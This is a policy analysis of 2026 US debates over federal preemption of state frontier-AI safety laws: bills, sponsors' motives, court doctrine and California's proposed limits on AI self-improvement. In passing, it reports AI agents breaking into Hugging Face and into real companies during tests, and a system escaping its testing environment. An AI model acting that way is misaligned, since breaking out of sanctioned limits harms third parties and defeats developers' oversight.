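On 19 November, 16 days after the midterms, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill replaces the July override with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Trahan had not published the full text by 29 November.

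Deciding which state laws are more protective may be difficult. Suppose a state required companies to report incidents within 48 hours, but only if somebody had been hurt. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its definition of an incident would be narrower. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and the result might depend on which method it used. The final text will need to specify which comparison applies.

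On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations. It would also let the government stop a model in an emergency.

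Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A Republican's support matters because House Democrats had wanted something close to a floor since March. But the sponsors were still writing the bill and asking for advice, so its most important details may change.

Neither proposal is much of a trade. Suppose state laws cost a company 10 and a federal law would cost it 9. If the federal law replaced the state laws (a ceiling), the company would pay 9. If it set a minimum and left the state laws in place (a floor), the company would still pay 10, plus the cost of any federal duty that the states don't already impose.

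Companies could still benefit from a federal floor. Federal duties might discourage states from passing their own laws, and an orderly procedure for emergencies could protect developers from sudden federal orders.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which supports preemption, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue, on the assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so even if it were right, replacing three frontier laws would produce only a small part of the gain.

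### How the proposals compare

All four proposals went beyond the state laws in some way. The Great American AI Act came closest to copying them, and its main additions were licensed verifiers and federal minimum standards. The others would also have let the government stop a dangerous model.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
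| Safety duties | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports within 15 days and licensed verifiers | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audits and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, with testing under discussion | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation per day, with lawsuits by federal and state attorneys general | Same, plus up to $10 million a day and possible prison for defying an emergency order | Commerce secretary might demand proof of reasonable precautions | Civil penalties |
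| Power to block a model | None | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Yes, subject to challenge in federal court | Yes, in an emergency |
| State laws | Overrides laws "specifically regulating" model development | July text overrides laws on three subjects, but the November revision keeps stronger ones | Overrides state AI laws, with the exact scope unpublished | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Expiry of the override | After three years | None in the July text | Unpublished | No override of stronger laws |
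| Compared with state laws | Mostly copies them, with some additions | Exceeds them | Exceeds them | Exceeds them, if the bill follows the outline |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft, reworked into the FRONTIER Act | In committee, with full revised text unpublished | No bill introduced | Outline only |

### What the midterms changed

Before the elections, a Democrat who wanted federal safety rules had to persuade Republicans to take them up, because Republicans controlled both chambers. An override of state laws was the obvious offer. From January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes, so Trahan no longer needs to give up stronger state laws just to have her bill considered.

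The timing suggests the result influenced her revision, but there may be other reasons too. Critics had been asking her to narrow the override since June, and she had already narrowed it once while her party was in the minority. Broadband Breakfast presents the change as one of several setbacks for the technology industry, which had also failed to stop a broad AI law in Connecticut.

Democrats need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and pass a floor, and President Trump has repeatedly asked Congress to override state AI laws. Obernolte and the FRONTIER Act's two other Republican sponsors agreed to a bill with a federal ceiling on three subjects, and some of them may not support a floor. Maloy's involvement shows that a few Republicans will, but a few House members cannot overcome a filibuster or a veto.

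The new majority may therefore have to offer an override again. It would be in a stronger bargaining position than Trahan was in June, and could ask for an override that covers fewer subjects, expires after a few years or takes effect only once the federal system is working. Republicans could also refuse and wait for the next election, which would leave the state laws in force without a federal standard.

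The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will expire. Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have not yet introduced theirs. In the Senate, Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who had already objected to the bill Cruz was negotiating, would by custom be its next chair.

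## Whether state laws or AI incidents moved Washington

From June 2026, the main proposals in Congress to override state AI laws also placed safety duties on frontier developers, unlike most earlier ones. State laws may have caused this change, as the forcing claim predicts. But in April Anthropic had revealed a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, and other alarming events followed over the summer. These events might have prompted the change even if no state had passed a frontier law.

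Four kinds of evidence can help to decide between the two explanations:

- Timing: federal safety proposals should appear soon after whatever caused them.
- Stated motives: sponsors should name the cause, ideally when they have nothing to gain by naming it.
- Copied text: federal bills should reuse the wording of state laws if those laws shaped them, although drafters also copy for convenience.
- Concessions: legislators who wanted preemption should accept safety duties they had resisted, in order to win votes for it.

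Concessions are the most important evidence on whether state laws forced Washington to act, because a legislator persuaded by an incident would already want the safety duties and would give up nothing by accepting them.

### Before and after April 2026

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic alerted the Trump administration to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (Steidler, 2026). In the six months between, companies faced a state frontier law, but nothing like Mythos had yet alarmed Washington. If state laws alone could bring about federal safety proposals, some should have appeared in that time.

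Most of the federal measures that appeared sought to preempt state laws and included no frontier safety duties. That November, a commentary in The Daily Item (2025) quoted Ted Cruz as saying the ten-year moratorium was "not at all dead". Cruz was also promoting the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies get renewable waivers from federal oversight. The White House's December order and March framework did not address catastrophic risk.

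Two Senate proposals were exceptions. In autumn 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Knapp writes that it would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. The bill went further than SB 53, but it was a separate safety bill, not an offer made in exchange for preemption. Marsha Blackburn's draft of 18 March 2026 is more consistent with the claim that state laws were pushing Washington toward a federal safety standard, because it combined preemption with a duty of care. So at least one Republican was offering both shortly before Mythos. But Jay Obernolte, who was seeking a bipartisan version in the House, still had no Democratic partner.

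| | October 2025 to March 2026 | April to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Sought preemption without frontier safety duties | Set up voluntary reviews of frontier models, then forced one off the market |
| House | Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defence bill | Members of both parties released three proposals with frontier safety duties |
| Senate | Hawley and Blumenthal proposed testing, and Blackburn proposed preemption with a duty of care | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed a duty of care and a power to block models |

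The White House's change of position is the best evidence that Mythos influenced Washington. In March the administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI development and offered no frontier safety rules in return. About ten weeks later, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review. Bullock dates the shift to the Mythos announcement and notes that the National Security Agency was to lead the reviews, which would look for offensive cyber capabilities. State laws give the White House little reason to set up such a programme. New York had also weakened its law in the meantime, through amendments Governor Hochul signed on 27 March.

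April is an imperfect dividing line, though, because Washington was already under other pressures. By then Congress had turned down preemption twice, the midterms were approaching, and Illinois was moving toward requiring audits. Voters in both parties also wanted more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier that year in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

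### What each incident changed

Mythos had the clearest effect on a particular legislator. Lori Trahan wrote in CommonWealth Beacon that the model's abilities had exposed the lack of any federal law on frontier AI. "After Mythos, I went to work trying to change that," she wrote, and said she then began negotiating with Obernolte. Those talks produced the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of 4 June.

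Eight days after the draft came out, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act six weeks after the order. Unlike the June draft, the Act set out a procedure for stopping a model and barred other officials from bypassing it over the same kind of risk. The Fable order is the most obvious reason to write such a rule, since the state laws contain nothing like it. But this connection is an inference, because the sponsors did not mention Fable in the statements they released with the bill.

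In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This happened too late to shape the FRONTIER Act much, since the U.S. House of Representatives text is dated 22 July, the same week the incident drew attention. The break-in did give the bill's sponsors a new argument. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced that a model had broken into real companies during one of its own tests. WestfordCAT's *Trahan urges Congress to approve the FRONTIER Act after AI security breaches* (2026) quotes Trahan's response, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," and her call for hearings, but the bill stayed in committee.

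On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The FRONTIER Act was already five days old, so the letter cannot have caused it. The letter may have helped keep attention on the subject during the summer.

In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that legislators quickly expressed concern, but that Trump called the issue a "hoax" and House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in detail at their policy lunch that week. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar kept negotiating, but they had begun before Amodei's call.

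Amodei's November essay appeared on the 30th, 11 days after Trahan released a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act and other members outlined the SAFE AI Act. The midterms are a more likely explanation for both bills than the essay is.

Incidents therefore seem to have changed what some legislators were willing to propose, and perhaps what the bills contained. Neither the incidents nor the state laws persuaded the president or the Speaker to support binding rules.

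### What the sponsors said

Trahan has given both explanations. She and Obernolte wrote a joint article to accompany the June draft, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), in which they cited the laws and proposals in California, New York and Illinois. They argued that protections should not depend on where people live and that companies should not have to follow "dozens of different legal regimes". They did not mention Mythos, but they opened with Trump's order on frontier models, which responded to the concerns Mythos had raised.

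On 10 June, Trahan told Hendrix that Mythos had demonstrated AI's enormous risks "in an instant". Two days later, according to her office, she wrote in the Boston Globe that the leadership of state lawmakers had "finally spurred the early stages of a federal response". Her Globe statement is the most direct from a federal sponsor that the states caused Congress to act.

Trahan had good reason to praise state lawmakers that week, because she was asking them to accept losing some of their power. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes Massachusetts legislators warning her that the draft could undo the state's consumer protections. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption.

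Trahan's account of Mythos was also convenient for her. In May 2025 she had attacked the proposed ten-year moratorium as a giveaway to the technology industry. In a letter a year later, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and its allies reminded her that she had strongly supported their campaign against preemption. Citing a sudden new danger to them was easier than saying she had changed her mind about state power. Still, the dates fit her account, and Bullock accepts it.

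Trahan had never wholly opposed a single national law. In a speech published by the House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025), she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was "not good for innovation, for business, or consumers". California had not yet passed SB 53, so her wish for uniform rules came before any state frontier law, although other state AI laws may have contributed to it.

The other sponsors' reasons changed with the news. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Jay Obernolte's office, 2026), only one of the six backers, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, mentioned state laws. She warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could leave the country behind China. None of the six mentioned Mythos by name. Seven weeks later, when Lori Trahan's office announced the FRONTIER Act, Houchin instead cited an advanced AI system that had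 escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week". Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had said nothing about state laws in June, praised the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork".

Houchin probably still cared about the patchwork of state laws, and Peters had probably known about it for some time. Politicians give the reasons most likely to appeal to the people they need at the time, so these statements show that both arguments were useful but are poor evidence of which one mattered more.

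### Text copied from the state laws

State laws clearly influenced the wording of the federal bills. One section of the June draft is headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". Both the FRONTIER Act and the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) require large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. They also define a foundation model by the same three features and require the same kind of summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using models inside the company.

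The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, is closer to California's SB 53 than the June draft was. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), left two of SB 53's exceptions out of its definition of catastrophic risk, including the one for information already publicly available from other sources. The FRONTIER Act restored both in nearly the same words and added California's category of incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

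The phrase "such mitigation" in the FRONTIER Act looks like a leftover from copying SB 53. SB 53 lists applying safeguards as one subject for a framework and reviewing whether they are adequate as the next. The FRONTIER Act omits the first subject but still refers to "such mitigation" in its version of the second.

Other parts, such as the 72-hour reporting deadline and the register of developers' owners, follow New York and Illinois. The July bill's audit clause requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", the same wording as the Illinois law. DLA Piper traces some of the June draft to older federal bills as well, including one to write CAISI into law.

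The incidents probably influenced at least one provision of the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 and the June draft cover models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the July bill adds cyber weapons. Mythos made the danger of cyber weapons obvious, but the sponsors left them out of the June draft, which they published two months after Mythos appeared.

Copied text is much stronger evidence that state laws served as a model for the federal bill than that they forced Washington to act, because a congressional office that wanted a bill quickly after Mythos would also have copied SB 53. Suppose someone thinks state pressure and AI incidents are equally likely to have caused the bill, and expects a 90% chance of heavy copying if state pressure did and a 70% chance if incidents did. Finding the copied text should raise their confidence in state pressure from 50% to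 only about 56%.

### What supporters of preemption conceded

State laws gave many Republicans a reason to want preemption, but not necessarily a reason to want safety rules. Thierer had urged Congress to adopt a national policy, arguing that states were importing "European-style" regulation. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an override of state laws. According to *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026), those who balked included Ted Lieu, who had led a House AI task force with Obernolte, and Sam Liccardo, a moderate who wanted a bipartisan deal.

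Their refusals suggest that state laws gave Democrats something Obernolte wanted, but did not make them eager to negotiate. Trahan agreed to negotiate only after Mythos.

Obernolte's own concession is harder to attribute to Mythos. Simple News Channel's *House talks look at blocking some state AI laws* (2026), a repost of Politico reporting, describes the May negotiations. According to three people familiar with them, Obernolte preferred light-touch or even voluntary rules that let companies decide whether to disclose certain information to the government, while Trahan wanted compulsory rules. Mythos had been public for weeks by then, and Obernolte evidently still did not think disclosure had to be mandatory. Yet the June draft made it mandatory, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

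Obernolte probably accepted these duties to keep a Democrat in the deal. Trahan described her terms to Hendrix similarly: "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." She called preemption without such a standard a moratorium. This is probably the best evidence that state laws contributed to the safety content of a federal bill. But it comes from anonymous accounts of private talks, and the White House's own change of position may have influenced Obernolte during the same weeks.

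Other Democrats set similar conditions. Ted Lieu said a federal ceiling would need "a very strong federal standard", according to his office. Senator Maria Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal rules were too weak. Neither ruled out a trade, but neither thought Republicans had offered enough.

The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026), from a group of House Democrats that included Lieu, said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The sponsors, Trahan and Obernolte, then made further concessions by narrowing the override and strengthening the federal duties. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the draft, endorsed the new bill, and Trahan said her office had worked with the group to address its concerns, according to Capitol Releases. Preemption had given the sponsors a reason to seek the critics' support, since a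 bill with no override would have faced much less opposition from them.

Some industry groups accepted the exchange too. Hendrix lists two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the June draft's supporters. Roll Call reports that a third, NetChoice, backed the effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". This support is consistent with the forcing claim but is only weak evidence for it, because many companies in such groups do not train frontier models and would have gained from preemption without having to hire an auditor.

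### A combined account

The two explanations are compatible. Mythos made Trahan and others want federal rules quickly, and state laws gave her something to offer Obernolte in return. SB 53 then supplied much of the bill's text.

The FRONTIER Act fits this well. Its duties to publish frameworks, report incidents and hire auditors all have close equivalents in state law, but its emergency power does not. Even so, the government could use that power only against a "catastrophic risk", a term whose definition in the bill comes mostly from California's SB 53.

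Two developments suggest that the bargain mattered less than the demand for federal safety rules. In November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed to let stronger state laws stand but kept the federal duties, so she evidently wanted those duties for their own sake. Legislators were also proposing safety rules outside any deal with the states. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, and no state frontier law includes either provision.

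The parts of the June draft that moved fastest were also separate from the override. InsideLowell's *House Panel Approves Key Trahan AI Priorities* reports that the House Science Committee approved several bills containing them later that month, including one on CAISI. The duties on frontier developers, which the sponsors had tied to preemption, got no committee vote. Tying them to preemption was supposed to help them pass, but it may have slowed them down. A bill to support a testing centre would have been easier to pass anyway than one under which OpenAI could be fined $1 million a day.

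Incidents probably explain why a bipartisan frontier bill appeared in 2026, and why later versions included a power to stop a model. State laws better explain the wording of the bill's disclosure and audit rules, and may explain why Obernolte agreed to make those rules compulsory. This gives some support to a weaker form of the forcing claim. Obernolte was a legislator seeking votes when he made that concession, and the Democrat he needed joined the negotiations because of Mythos.

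### What the evidence cannot separate

Between September 2025 and April 2026, there was a state frontier AI law but no incident like Mythos, so that period shows how the federal government responded to a state law alone. No such incident has happened without a state frontier law already in place, so nobody can observe what Congress would have done about Mythos if SB 53 had failed. It might have passed nothing, written a weaker disclosure law from scratch, or moved faster because there was no preemption to fight over.

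AI incidents may also have moved Washington partly by increasing pressure from the states. Bullock expects that growing risks will make it possible to pass state laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026. If companies and Republicans expected the same, Mythos would have made a federal ceiling more valuable to them by raising the chance of stricter state laws. The incident would then have started the process, but pressure from the states would still have been essential. A timeline cannot show whether Mythos influenced Congress this way or directly.

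The Senate talks are even harder to assess. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, before either SB 53 or Mythos. Without a published text, nobody outside the talks can tell how much of the reported duty of care or blocking power was new.

The most useful missing evidence is what Obernolte was offering Democrats before April 2026. If his early drafts already included compulsory safety duties, he put them there because he wanted to override state laws, not because of Mythos. If the drafts contained only preemption and voluntary measures, the state laws had given him a reason to want a deal but not enough reason to accept compulsory duties in exchange.

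## Whether states could keep up the pressure and settle for a deal

In late 2026 California began considering frontier AI rules far stricter than any state had enacted. That should make companies more willing to accept federal safety duties, but only if they believe the state will pass such rules and courts will uphold them. Supporters of state laws worry that Congress will override the states and that the federal rules will then achieve little.

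### Whether courts would uphold the laws

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not burden such commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This principle, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, is aimed mainly at laws that favor a state's own businesses. The frontier laws treat local and outside developers alike, so a company challenging one would have to base its case on the law's effects in other states.

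The Supreme Court made that complaint much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but farmers there raise very little of it, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers asked the Court to strike down any state law whose practical effect was to control business outside the state, but none of the nine justices accepted such a rule.

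The justices split over an older test, under which a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. Four justices would have let the producers try to prove that California's law failed this test. A fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, agreed that the burden might be substantial, but she voted for California, which won 5–4, because she thought courts could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty.

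A transparency law should pass this test easily, because publishing a safety framework costs a large developer little and delays nothing. A ban on releasing dangerous models is more likely to fail, because holding back a product nationwide for three months could impose a burden of billions of dollars. Barrett's reasoning might not protect the ban, since courts are used to weighing money against physical safety. The state would argue that preventing a biological attack is worth far more than the delay, and the company would call the danger speculative. The result would probably depend on how good the state's evidence was.

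Rules on what a company does internally raise a further problem. The pork law applied to meat sold in California, but a limit on how a developer uses its computers in Texas doesn't depend on a sale anywhere. Older decisions, which *Ross* left standing, suggest that a state may not directly regulate dealings wholly outside its borders. California is best placed to meet this objection because most of the large developers are run from there. New York would have a weaker claim to control how a California company trains a model in Texas.

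Free-speech objections are more of a threat to transparency laws. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Other compelled statements usually face a stricter test. In 2024 an appeals court applied a stricter test to California's content moderation law and ruled against it, and the state later agreed not to enforce parts of the law. A second California law required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The same court found that this law probably violated the First Amendment too.

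The children's law is the closer parallel to SB 53 because both make companies write risk assessments. But whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a more technical question than what children should read, and SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds. A challenge to SB 53 would more likely fail than succeed, though a company could reasonably bring one.

Strict laws are safer on this point because they mostly govern conduct rather than speech. The main exception concerns open-weight models. Some courts have treated software code as speech, and a developer could argue that publishing a model's weights deserves the same protection.

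### Whether states would pass stricter laws

Governors blocked the strictest frontier rules until the autumn of 2026. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul removed the release ban from New York's bill. But in an order of 18 September, Newsom asked state agencies how California could require an emergency "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes Newsom's change of course to public alarm over the summer's AI break-ins.

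The agencies reported two months later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they recommended that:

- the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards
- independent evaluators test models during training, development and deployment
- the state have power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
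- the state have power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

SB 1047 contained no limits on AI self-improvement. On 7 December, the first day of the new session, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta put forward a bill that would set them, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that leading developers could spend on self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter.

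Developers would also publish monthly reports on how much computing power they used for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the figures. Becker expects the bill to cover the five developers moving fastest. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider package that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

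Courts usually allow states to require factual disclosures like the monthly figures. The limits on computing are legally riskier, especially for work in data centres outside California. They should also put more pressure on Anthropic's rivals than on Anthropic, because its chief executive had proposed a similar waiting period a week earlier.

California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether any of this becomes law. In November he promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). This strong commitment doesn't include a cap on self-improvement.

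Newsom's change of position is weaker evidence, because he can gain from demanding strict rules that somebody else will have to sign and enforce. He is leaving office and, as Kuang notes, will probably run for president in 2028. The two auditing bills he signed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, require much less of developers and don't make them hire an auditor.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed both of these modest bills, warning that a California-only auditing system would fragment regulation. Yet the association had supported the June draft in Congress, which would also have required audits. This is weak evidence that state laws push companies to accept a federal standard, since most of the association's members would never have needed a frontier audit.

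State law may also come too late to affect a company's immediate plans. Newsom wanted a special session because laws passed in one could take effect at once, but Wolffe thinks the decision to call one will more likely fall to Becerra. Without a special session, a bill signed in the autumn of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, state legislators Bores, Gounardes and Didech still wanted legislation but thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They asked the leading developers to agree on a pace among themselves, with outsiders checking that they kept to it.

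California may have about an even chance of giving officials some form of shutdown power by the end of 2027. A cap on self-improvement seems less likely. Both estimates are guesses. A year earlier, either measure would have seemed a remote possibility.

In the earlier model's example, doubt about whether stricter state laws would survive in court would cancel most of the pressure gained by making those laws more likely. Existing state laws cost a company 10, and a one-in-five chance of stricter laws costing another 200 made it willing to accept federal rules costing up to 45. If that chance rises to one in two, the expected cost of state law becomes 10 + 0.5 × 200, or 110, and the company would accept federal rules costing up to 99. If the company also expects courts to strike down the stricter laws half the time, the expected cost is only 60 and the limit falls to 54.

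### Whether anyone could deliver the deal

State legislators cannot promise companies that they will stop at a certain point, because a legislature cannot bind its successors and no state can bind another. Only Congress can make that promise, and it doesn't need the states' permission. But members of Congress listen to the people defending state laws, and those people want different things.

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders their minimum terms for a federal law in a letter published by ARI (2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that lets states go further. The signatories include Alex Bores, consumer groups, AI safety groups such as Encode, and the child-safety group Common Sense Media, but no unions. The letter mentions rules on children's chatbots only as another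 issue that deserves attention, so Common Sense Media signed minimum terms that left out its own main concern.

The demand for a floor may be less firm than it looks. Public Knowledge signed the letter two months after endorsing the FRONTIER Act, which at that point overrode state laws on three subjects. Another signatory, the Alliance for Secure AI, had opposed the June draft in conditional terms. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A strict federal ceiling could meet that condition. The signatories warn in the letter against giving up strong state laws for "weaker federal standards" and don't discuss trading them for stronger ones.

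Americans for Responsible Innovation took a harder line. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The summer's incidents may also have persuaded groups that had been open to a trade in July to ask for more by September.

State lawmakers' objections were partly about timing. Knapp wrote in August that more than 250 of them had opposed overriding state AI laws, arguing that Congress should not take away states' authority before establishing meaningful protections of its own. By that reasoning, some of them might accept preemption once federal rules were working. But they make up only about 3% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators and have no authority to speak for the rest.

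Unions have been pursuing different laws, which cover AI in the workplace. On 30 September Newsom signed bills that stop employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, make them disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and restrict surveillance at work. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) quotes Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, calling for more rules of this kind. A federal law that overrode all state AI laws could wipe these out. If it overrode only frontier safety laws, they would stay in place, and unions would have little reason to fight it or help pass it.

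A deal could reflect that difference by overriding only the state rules that federal duties would replace. Bullock called this "a very reasonable compromise" and expected most of the AI safety community, along with other opponents such as child-safety advocates, to support it or stay neutral.

The FRONTIER Act's narrower override partly tested this prediction in July. A narrow override can evidently reduce the opposition without ending it. The bill won over Bullock and Public Knowledge, but Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted critical changes, and the September letter's signers asked for a floor.

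A deal that satisfied child-safety groups and unions by leaving alone the state laws they support might win enough votes, because a bill needs 60 senators rather than the consent of every advocacy group. But it would also break up the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. If Congress later weakened the federal frontier rules, AI safety groups might have to defend them without those allies.

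### What states lose after a deal

While states can still legislate, a company that lobbies to cut a federal regulator's funding risks provoking stricter state laws. Once Congress has preempted state laws, that risk largely disappears, but the company may still prefer a weak regulator. The federal rules would then depend on whether Congress and the president were willing to support them.

There is some reason to doubt that goodwill. Both House drafts of 2026 put the Commerce Department in charge, and Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. Even a willing agency can be slow. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but Khan points out that four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. If a frontier AI law followed the same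 course, companies could spend four years under neither state nor federal reporting rules.

Federal rules may also become outdated, since state AI laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, as Bullock observes.

States would keep some influence through their general laws. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Focal News reports that he is also investigating xAI's Grok chatbot. Suits like these might survive a federal override of state frontier safety laws, depending on the legal claims. But they usually follow an incident, while the frontier laws are meant to prevent one.

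#### An expiry date

An override that lapses after a few years would give states their power back unless Congress acted again. The June draft's override would have lapsed after three years, but Roll Call reports that CAISI's authorities would have ended then too, leaving the federal licensing system without an administrator just as states regained their powers. That might have encouraged both sides to negotiate a renewal, since companies would not want the state laws back and safety groups would not want to lose the agency.

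Temporary overrides tend to outlast their original terms, though. In 1998 the Internet Tax Freedom Act barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Renewing an override is easier than passing one because by then businesses are used to it and states have stopped enforcing their own laws.

#### A floor, or a ceiling with waivers

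A federal floor best protects states' leverage because they keep the power to go further, but it also gives companies the least reason to make concessions. Hung favours arrangements in between, including federal baselines, conditional preemption, and waivers for individual states.

Federal law bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver to set stricter ones, which other states may then copy. California used this power for decades. Then in June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled the waivers behind its plan to phase out new petrol cars, and the state went to court to get them back. A waiver therefore gives a state little protection when the federal government opposes its policy, which is when the state would most need it.

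#### An override that waits for federal rules

Congress could also leave state laws in force until the federal ones are working. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 similarly lets states regulate a workplace hazard until a federal standard on that hazard takes effect. After that, a state needs federal approval for its own programme, which must be at least as effective as the federal one.

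The same method would suit frontier AI because some duties would take much longer to set up than others. Khan thinks that Congress could copy SB 53's definitions and penalties immediately, but that reliable ways to measure self-improvement or loss of control don't yet exist. The override could therefore cover safety frameworks within months, but audits only after licensed auditors had started work.

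If SB 53 stayed in force until CAISI was ready, a developer that wanted a single national rule would also have a reason to lobby for CAISI's funding. Much would depend on who decided when the federal system was ready. A hostile Commerce secretary could declare it ready on the first day, so Congress would do better to tie preemption to an event that outsiders could verify, such as a licensed auditor completing its first assessment.

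A delayed start protects states only at the beginning, since a later administration could stop enforcing the federal rules. Congress could guard against that by letting state laws take effect again if, for instance, CAISI's funding fell below a set amount or no licensed auditors remained. Companies would dislike the uncertainty, but they could reduce it by supporting the agency. This seems the most promising of the remedies because developers can reasonably object to following two sets of rules but would find it harder to defend a period with none.

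### The case for accepting a ceiling

Supporters of regulation who hold out for state power could miss the chance for a federal law, which states cannot replace. Bullock makes this argument even though he rejected the June draft. He thinks AI could create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two, and that only the federal government could handle them. It would need years to hire experts and learn how to regulate the technology, so in his view each year spent arguing about preemption delays that work.

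Bullock expects that if a bill failed, the White House and the security agencies would still deal with dangerous models case by case, as they did when they forced Fable 5 off the market, with little transparency and doubtful legal authority. He also thinks a federal law would be worth having even under an unenthusiastic Commerce secretary, because the legal powers would be ready if an incident changed the administration's mind.

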